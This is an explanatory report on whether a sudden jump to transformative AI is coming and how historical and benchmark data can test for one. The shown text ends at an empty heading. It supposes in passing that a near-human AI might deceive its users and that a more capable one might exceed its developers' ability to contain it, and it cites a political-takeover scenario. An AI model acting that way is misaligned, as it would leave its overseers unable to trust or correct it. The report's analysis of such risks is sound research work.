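# Sudden transitions to transformative AI: how to judge whether one is coming, what can be foreseen and how to prepare

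## What a sudden transition to transformative AI would be

A sudden transition to transformative AI would be an abrupt change from a world economy where people do most intellectual work to one where AI systems match or exceed them at most of it. These systems would run in very large numbers in data centres. Researchers disagree on whether to expect a sudden transition, and many of those who doubt it expect the world to reach the same point more gradually.

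*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the best-known description of what might follow such a transition. He summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved mathematical theorems (AI systems now do this) or write extremely good novels. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The chips used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams.

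Amodei returned to the image of AI as a country in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He asks readers to suppose that the country appears somewhere in about 2027, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. (The number of copies that a stock of chips can run has to be calculated separately.) Readers are to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state, facing a country that takes ten mental actions for each one of ours. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect, because the inhabitants' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien.

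The thought experiment assumes a sudden jump, but that is not by itself evidence that one is coming. Amodei describes AI's actual progress as a "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability. In 2024 he rejected the idea that the world would be transformed in seconds or days, because factories take time to build and biological experiments take time to run.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Because the first definition is about effects and the second is about ability, AI can meet one without meeting the other. An AGI that nobody used would not be transformative, but a set of narrower systems that remade medicine, energy and manufacturing would count as transformative even if none of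 them could do a lawyer's job.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, uses "powerful AI" to mean something well beyond AGI and close to superintelligence. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One possible driver is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help build the next. If this compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion.

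A jump, which much of the literature calls a discontinuity, is progress that far exceeds what the earlier trend predicted and arrives all at once or nearly so. People often confuse it with fast continuous growth or with transformative AI arriving early. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a post on an AI safety forum, separates the three, and some invented numbers show the difference.

Suppose the best AI model scores 100 on a test of general ability, and the top score has risen by 10 points a year for a decade. If the next model scores 200, that is a jump, because ten years of progress at the old rate have arrived in one step. If the yearly gains are instead 10, 20, 40 and 80 points, that is fast continuous growth. The score reaches 250 after four years, and growth is much faster than in the previous decade, but someone who noticed the gains doubling could have predicted it. AGI could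 also arrive early without a jump or acceleration. If a score of 250 marks AGI and the best model already scores 230, steady gains of 10 points a year will reach it in two years.

The three also interact. Continuous growth may reach superintelligence sooner than discontinuous growth, even though it sounds slower. If AI that speeds up research a little comes before AI that speeds it up a lot, the extra progress starts to accumulate years earlier than it would if no speedup came until AI crossed a single threshold.

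The phrase "hard takeoff" is also ambiguous about when the jump happens. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel distinguished two hypotheses it could refer to. The first is sudden emergence, a jump *to* AGI, which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to extremely capable ones. The second is an explosive aftermath, in which AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes this as a discontinuity *from* AGI.

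A sudden arrival of AGI and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. AGI might emerge gradually over a decade, and the explosion might begin only when those systems took over AI research. Or a surprising invention might produce AGI suddenly, after which progress stalled for lack of chips. Evidence for one hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. For instance, an argument that AGI could rapidly redesign itself does not show that AGI would arrive suddenly.

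### Four places where a jump could occur

A jump in one part of AI progress need not show up in the others, so it is worth distinguishing between what the best models can do, how fast AI research is moving, how much AI labour is in use, and what the public knows.

An imaginary company has a model that can do the work of an accountant or a programmer, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. One Monday it switches on a new data centre that can run a million. The amount of AI labour in use grows a hundredfold overnight, but the model's abilities have not changed, and newspapers have been reporting on the construction for two years.

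On Tuesday the company moves half of the copies from bookkeeping to AI research. Research may speed up sharply, even though the model is the same. It may also barely speed up, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments and the new researchers could spend much of their time waiting for them. Experiments would then be a bottleneck, a step that stays slow and limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

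Suppose the research does lead to a better model, which the company keeps secret for nine months and improves by the same amount each month. Nobody inside the company sees a jump, but on the day of release the public sees nine months of progress at once. Ability could also jump alone. For example, a new training method might deliver in one step the progress forecasters had expected over five years, but in a model so expensive to run that the company can afford only two hundred copies.

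By this division, Amodei's "country of geniuses" is mainly a jump in labour. Training a large model takes a great many chips, which can run copies of the model once training ends. A workforce of millions could therefore appear within days, even if the model's ability were exactly on trend. Amodei himself reports acceleration in the pace of research. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already substantially speeding up work on the company's next models, and that AI able to build its successor on its own might be one or two years off.

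### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but may still be right about the mechanism. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised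 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He used the word "singularity" partly to claim that our existing models of the world would stop working past that point.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, the process should either stall or keep accelerating, and that gradual progress would require an unlikely balance of diminishing returns. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms that trade with and copy one another, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking how much further ability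 a mind gains when it reinvests its ability in improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. His categories measure elapsed time, which is one reason later writers confused "fast" with "discontinuous".

### Three positions

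Some people, most notably Yudkowsky, think a jump is likely. They suspect that general intelligence has a threshold, since human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly, yet only humans build cities. Self-improvement might have a threshold too, much as uranium needs to reach critical mass to sustain a chain reaction. A system just above the threshold would keep improving its successors, while one just below it would stall after a few improvements.

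This route to a jump requires several claims to be true. The *Summary* of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists three: that AI systems will become able to raise their own general intelligence, that this intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that the outcome will be a break in human history. Many people accept the first claim but not the second, which Thorstad also doubts.

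The rival view is that change will be fast but continuous. Its most influential advocate is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that most technologies consist of many small inventions, and that a version missing a few of them usually works, but less well. With so much money at stake, somebody will build and sell the worse version first. Christiano therefore expects the world to have changed a great deal before AI reaches human level. He and Yudkowsky both expect very rapid progress once AI can do everything people can. They disagree about the years just before that point, and so about whether the threshold exists.

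AI Impacts takes a view closer to Christiano's. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chance of a large jump in any given technology quite low and finds the arguments that AGI is a special case uncompelling, "but not decisively so". In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, Garfinkel recalled that opinion among people who worry about AI moved the same way in the late 2010s. He credited much of the shift to a 2018 post by Christiano but saw no clear reason why it could not have appeared in the mid-2000s, which suggests that new evidence explains little of the change. Another participant doubted that many individuals had changed their minds at all and thought that newcomers had altered the mix. In either case, this shift in opinion is weak evidence about AI.

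The remaining position is that AI capability may advance quickly while daily life, firms and governments change slowly, because diffusion, the spread of an existing capability into ordinary use, takes time. Amodei lists many constraints: cells grow at a fixed speed, some questions lack data, chaotic systems are hard to predict, clinical trials are slow, and people are slow to change their habits. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact than they might have, because of regulation or misplaced fear. He does not accept the strong form of the view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and expects AI to find ways around many of the constraints over time. Slow diffusion is compatible with either of the other two positions, since hospitals could take ten years to reorganise around a model even if its capabilities had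 jumped in a week.

### Why the difference matters

A sudden transition would most directly affect how much warning people get. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a gradual path that gives governments and others time to prepare, and a sudden one with little warning, on which conventional wisdom still places transformative AI far in the future. But people may not act even on a gradual path, because if progress is slow enough, they may get used to each new system and never find a moment that seems to call for a response. A jump would be noticeable if it happened in public, though perhaps too late to help.

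A sudden jump in AI ability could leave developers no chance to correct mistakes. If progress is continuous, they can study systems slightly below human ability, find that one of them deceives its users clumsily, and work on the fault before a more skilful version exists. They can also use those systems to help fix it. After a jump, the first AI to show the fault may already be too capable for its developers to contain. But continuous progress is of limited help if it all happens within a few weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues, without relying on a jump, that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons, would then come in rapid succession.

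According to AI Impacts, a large jump is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. If progress is gradual, rivals have systems nearly as good, and Alexander expects states and companies to compete as usual, with many chances to influence the outcome and nobody in control of it. This contrast is less clear if growth is continuous but fast, because a given lead is then worth more. If research ran at ten times the present pace, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth five years of progress at today's pace, and it might be able to keep its advances secret for those six months.

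## Deciding what counts as a jump

To judge whether a real technology has jumped, someone has to choose a measure, decide what the earlier trend was, and decide how far above that trend counts as a jump. Each of these choices can change the verdict.

### Counting years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the most developed procedure, which measures the size of a jump in years. The researcher takes the last known value of a measure and the rate at which it had been rising, calculates how long it would have taken to reach the new value at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, after rising by two units a year, and a new development has now taken it to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the development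 came 95 years early.

If the measure had been growing by a constant percentage, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences:

years ahead = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure has been growing by 2% a year and then quadruples in a single year. Quadrupling at 2% takes 70 years, so the measure is now 69 years ahead of its trend, which makes this a 69-year jump. If the measure had been doubling every year, quadrupling would take two years, so the same rise would be only a one-year jump. A ten-year jump in a field that doubles yearly requires a 2,048-fold rise within one year. Cut-offs that suit the history of bridges and ships may therefore exclude leaps in AI that most people would find extremely abrupt.

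AI Impacts disregards jumps of less than ten years ahead of trend, and calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of at least 100 years large. It also asks whether a jump is robust, meaning that the new value clearly departs from an established trend, which is a matter of researchers' judgement. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, the trend is uncertain, so a value far from the best-guess line is not very surprising. For example, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, which is a robust jump. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also far above the old trend, but it does not count as robust because it was unclear what to expect after Djoser.

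AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising values in a row. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up does not count as a jump. It also excludes measures that start from zero, since every new kind of device produces one step up from zero.

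Choosing the measure is harder to reduce to rules. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took over a week. Measured by the time needed to send a 140-character message, the cable was about two thousand years ahead of trend. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable brought no progress on that measure.

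### How often jumps have happened

The main application of the method is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group revised heavily up to 2020. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching online for images of steep graphs. They pursued those for which they could find data, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. (Katja Grace's summary of the work mentions 37 trends at the start and 38 at the end.)

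Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
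| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
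| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the data were too poor to make this remarkable.

Those figures add up to 63 events, yet AI Impacts also reports 88 discontinuities, because one event can break several trends. For example, Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight in a modified bomber set a record both for passengers and for military loads. The ten events in the table together produced 14 large, robust discontinuities. Grace considers the number of events more meaningful, since anyone can increase the number of discontinuities by adding similar measures.

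Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. This share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. The yearly rate was much lower, at about one such jump per thousand years of each trend.

Jumps were also more common in measures of a product feature, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. One likely reason is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in 1918. The army probably could have done this earlier, but it would have had little reason to, since the gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. A large jump in one feature of an AI system would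 therefore be weaker evidence than a smaller jump in its overall usefulness.

Many famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, which had begun falling steeply before the drug was widely used. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noted that lesser-known advances often precede famous ones and reduce or eliminate the jump. The laser, for instance, followed electrical discharge lamps and the explosively driven flashes of the 1940s. He also noted that the first version of a new technology is usually close to useless. The first transatlantic cable failed after a few weeks, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing.

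The study's most useful finding for anyone trying to prepare may be that improvement is often rapid after the first version. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend from a higher level.

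The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, Wikipedia's history of technology. He took 50 technologies from it, read about each and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test of robustness, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly one technology in ten over its whole history. For a technology that does jump at some point, he put the chance of the jump happening in any given year at about 1%.

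AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies. He considered seven of them plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts' measurements confirmed three. That fits his guess of a third reasonably well, though the sample is tiny. His list also has a selection problem, because Wikipedia's editors favour technologies that became famous, and he suspected that his own interest in jumps made him see too many. For AI, he raised the figure to about 30%, based on judgement rather than a formal method.

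Neither base rate can settle what will happen with AI, but together they suggest that large jumps are uncommon, though not extremely rare. The relevant base rate also depends on the question being asked, because AI has so many measures that it is much more likely to jump on at least one of them than on one chosen beforehand.

### Two causes of past jumps

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump from a new physical effect. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. This figure had risen from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and for the first nuclear weapons it was about 4,500. Nuclear weapons release the energy that binds the nucleus of an atom, which is far larger than the chemical energy released by earlier explosives. They also depend on a chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material, so a much smaller bomb of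 the same design would not have worked.

Grace mentions two other features that may have contributed. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. And by the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth attempting on a huge scale, so there were no earlier small, weak nuclear bombs from which to extrapolate. Korzekwa treats the bomb as the clearest exception to his rule about useless first versions, because wartime secrecy and scarce materials pushed its designers to solve the practical problems before testing anything. But the jump was specific to one measure, and AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

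The jump in superconducting temperatures came with slightly more warning. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. This raised the record only modestly but greatly surprised theorists, and the following year a related material passed 90 kelvin. In 1986, someone would have needed to know the theory, not just the temperature record, to have good reason for alarm.

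The other cause is a threshold in something other than the quantity being measured. Aircraft improved fairly steadily in both speed and range from 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for crossing speed, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed entered the record at once.

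A missile had to be very fast to meet the threshold of crossing the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. Grace roughly calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. In the 1940s, the fastest aircraft that could carry a military load across flew at 288 knots. So the first missile to cross was bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin, however gradually rockets had improved up to then.

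Grace points out that this jump was predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anybody who plotted both could have estimated when rockets would reach the speed needed for an intercontinental flight. A forecaster who looked only at the record for Atlantic crossings would have seen no sign of the jump, because missiles did not enter that record until 1957. In such cases, it is useful to track the quality that keeps a new technology from competing. For AI workers, that might be the reliability needed to do a whole job unaided.

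### The choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for voyages to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic to fill it, and it lost money for years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because the researchers had no long record for ships in general. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of those warships, it was 416 years ahead by cargo capacity and 407 by weight.

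The warships had not really been growing exponentially, however. Their growth *rate* was rising too, and a hyperbola fits them better. On an exponential curve, size doubles in equal intervals. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The formula AI Impacts used was:

capacity = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. The expression in the inner brackets falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, at which point the predicted capacity is infinite. Against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by capacity and about 13 by weight.

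Those small numbers are partly an artefact. The trend predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however large it was. Any curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date limits the size of jumps in this way, and the limit tightens as the date approaches. The forecast was also wrong, since nobody built a ship with a greater length or volume than the *Great Eastern* for more than forty years.

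*Discontinuous Progress*, an earlier study by Sempere, compared the same ship by length and found that other passenger ships took 41 years to catch up. This figure relies on hindsight. It differs from the 400-year figure largely because shipbuilding sped up after 1858, so later ships closed the gap much sooner than the old exponential trend implied. The *Great Eastern* was about ten, forty or four hundred years early, depending on the question.

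Splitting a record into periods has a similar effect. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the land speed record when it treated the whole series as one linear trend. When it treated the record as several trends, it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years.

This matters for AI because many people already expect its progress to accelerate. If they fit an accelerating curve after a surprising model appears, they can nearly always make the model look expected. They can guard against this by writing down the curve, and the range of results it allows, before the next model comes out. Reporting the result for more than one curve also helps. If a model is well ahead of both an exponential and a reasonable accelerating trend, the case for a jump is much stronger than if it is ahead of only the exponential.

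### Ability has no natural scale

Ships can be measured in tons, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that intelligence has no comparable measure. People disagree about what intelligence is, a problem Ord considers well known. He thinks they have paid much less attention to a second problem: even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine what number to give each one. The second-ranked system might be slightly behind the first or far behind it.

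Ord's example is chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Elo is the logarithm of another measure, which Ord calls strength, and a player with twice an opponent's strength has odds of two to one. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen along roughly a straight line, so people often describe progress in computer chess as linear. But adding a constant number of points each year multiplies strength by a constant factor. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

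Some invented ratings show how this can affect the search for jumps. A program's rating rises from 2000 to 2100 to 2200 in successive years, and then to 2600 the next year. At the old rate of 100 points a year, the last step is four years of progress in one, so the program is three years ahead. Converting the ratings into strength, with the first set at 1, gives 1, 1.8, 3.2 and 32. An exponential curve fitted to the first three values again puts the program three years ahead, but a straight line through them puts it about 25 years ahead, which AI Impacts would call a moderate jump.

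Measuring surprises in years makes the result somewhat less dependent on the choice of scale, because a year is the same length on every scale. But this works only if the analyst changes the curve along with the scale, and with so few data points it is often unclear which curve is right.

Some scales also have no upper limit even when the ability they measure does. Suppose one system makes a mistake once in every hundred steps, and its successor once in every thousand. The average run between mistakes has grown tenfold, but accuracy has risen only from 99% to 99.9%. If a later system never made a mistake, its average run would be infinite, while its accuracy would be 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the average run. It could become infinite for a certain kind of computer work while the model still lacked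 creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise treats the link between measurable scores and general intelligence as unclear. It recommends comparing several independent trends and placing more confidence in them where they agree. A jump that appears on only one scale could easily be an artifact of how that scale is built.

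### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which avoids having to measure ability. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently. A "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth on record, and this report calls it fast continuous growth.

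The test is appealing because output covers the whole economy, so one impressive product cannot decide the result. It also addresses whether weaker systems will have visibly changed the world before the most powerful ones arrive, which people preparing for AI need to know. Christiano considers output a good indicator of other large effects, including military ones.

The industrial revolution passes this test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same ratio to estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years, and finds apparent failures only before 3000 BC. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, for instance, but had never before doubled within four thousand years. An earlier failure seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, although records from that time are very sparse. A failure this century would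 therefore have few precedents, all of them ancient and poorly measured.

But the economy could fail the test without any jump in AI. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and still be too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it transforms everything. In the comments, Christiano worked out how fast AI output can grow before the economy fails the test, assuming that AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100, which almost doubled the total, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The economy therefore passes the test only if AI output grows no faster than about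 threefold a year.

If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 12.5, and it takes the total from 112.5 to 225. Over the previous four years the total rose by only about an eighth, because AI produced almost nothing at the start of that period. The economy therefore fails the test even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

Christiano had originally given a 30% chance to a fast takeoff on this definition. In the same discussion he raised it to 40–50%, but put almost all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to the much more abrupt scenarios that some of his critics expect. He also thought that whether a takeoff counts as fast might depend on how statisticians value AI research compared with other intellectual work. Price indexes also give weight to goods that AI does not affect. If AI made half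 the goods in a basket ten times cheaper, the basket would cost 55% of its old price. If it made them ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost about 50%, so a huge difference in AI's ability would barely change measured output.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who contributed to the AI Impacts study, raises a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that people should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come years before growth speeds up. New products need factories and established firms resist competition, which slows growth, but a political or military takeover might take less time. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many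 workers but could still be worth using as a political strategist.

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is that European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, whereas world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. One commenter replied that growth had been unusually fast before 1700. Britain's population, for instance, had grown by 0.39% a year since 1500, nearly three times the rate of the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought, but still expected that the acceleration in output and the point of no return could come at different times. He considered the share prices of AI companies a significantly better signal than world output, though still not a great one.

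## Testing whether AI progress has already jumped

Researchers and commentators have reported sudden leaps in AI ability several times since 2022. Enough test scores now exist to check these reports with the method AI Impacts applied to ships and bridges. The earliest reports were about individual skills.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On multi-step arithmetic, for example, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose well above it. The paper was cited more than 5,500 times in four years, according to *Emergence* (2025). If abilities do arrive this way, tests of small models can't be used to predict what a larger one will do.

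Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores tend to rise sharply when a test accepts only exactly correct answers, even though the probability a model assigns to each piece of the correct answer increases smoothly with scale.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole task about 0.5% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times). At 95% accuracy per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. A researcher who counts only completed tasks sees almost no progress and then a leap. The leap matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, but a researcher who tracked accuracy per step could have predicted it.

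Later work has not fully settled the dispute. Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother scoring. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an even clearer case. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (fragments of words). Before that point, the models could make little use of information from earlier in the same text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar transitions in very small models.

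*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites research that traces many supposedly emergent abilities to two predictable improvements: larger models make better use of examples in a prompt, and developers train them to follow instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming to have found an emergent ability first try a continuous score, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove worked examples. It also recommends looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible change.

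So some narrow skills probably do arrive suddenly, though fewer than the 2022 paper suggested. Such jumps are weak evidence for a jump in general ability, because a model has thousands of skills, and if each has its own threshold, the average can still rise smoothly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Looking for a jump in general ability requires a measure that covers many skills and many years. Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rarely work, because models often go from failing one to scoring nearly full marks within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

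The index uses a statistical technique from school examinations. It gives each AI model an ability and each test a difficulty, and picks the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

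In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without such reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

Epoch's two trend lines also show a step. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the older line was at 132.6 and the newer one at 137.3, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The lines then moved further apart. The older line would have reached about 144 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, nearly three years ahead of the older trend. Most of that lead built up gradually over the 21 months after o1-mini's release, so only the initial lead of about nine months could count as a jump.

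To find out whether any later model jumped, its distance from the newer line can be converted into time:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend) ÷ points gained per year

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −1.8 |

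None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record was more than about six weeks ahead of the line. This slightly overstates how well the trend fits, because Epoch fitted the line to those same 13 models. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The data end in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

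To meet AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, a model would have to score about 140 points above the ECI trend. That is more than the 108-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and the weakest model in Epoch's data, a small chatbot from April 2023 that scored 54.

For June 2026, Epoch gave a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 158.9 and 166.9. This interval suggests a more useful threshold: a model would be a clear surprise if it scored about five points above the trend line, or four months ahead of it. A lead of that size would show that something unusual had happened, but it would be far too small to count as a sudden transition.

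### Epoch's test on four measures

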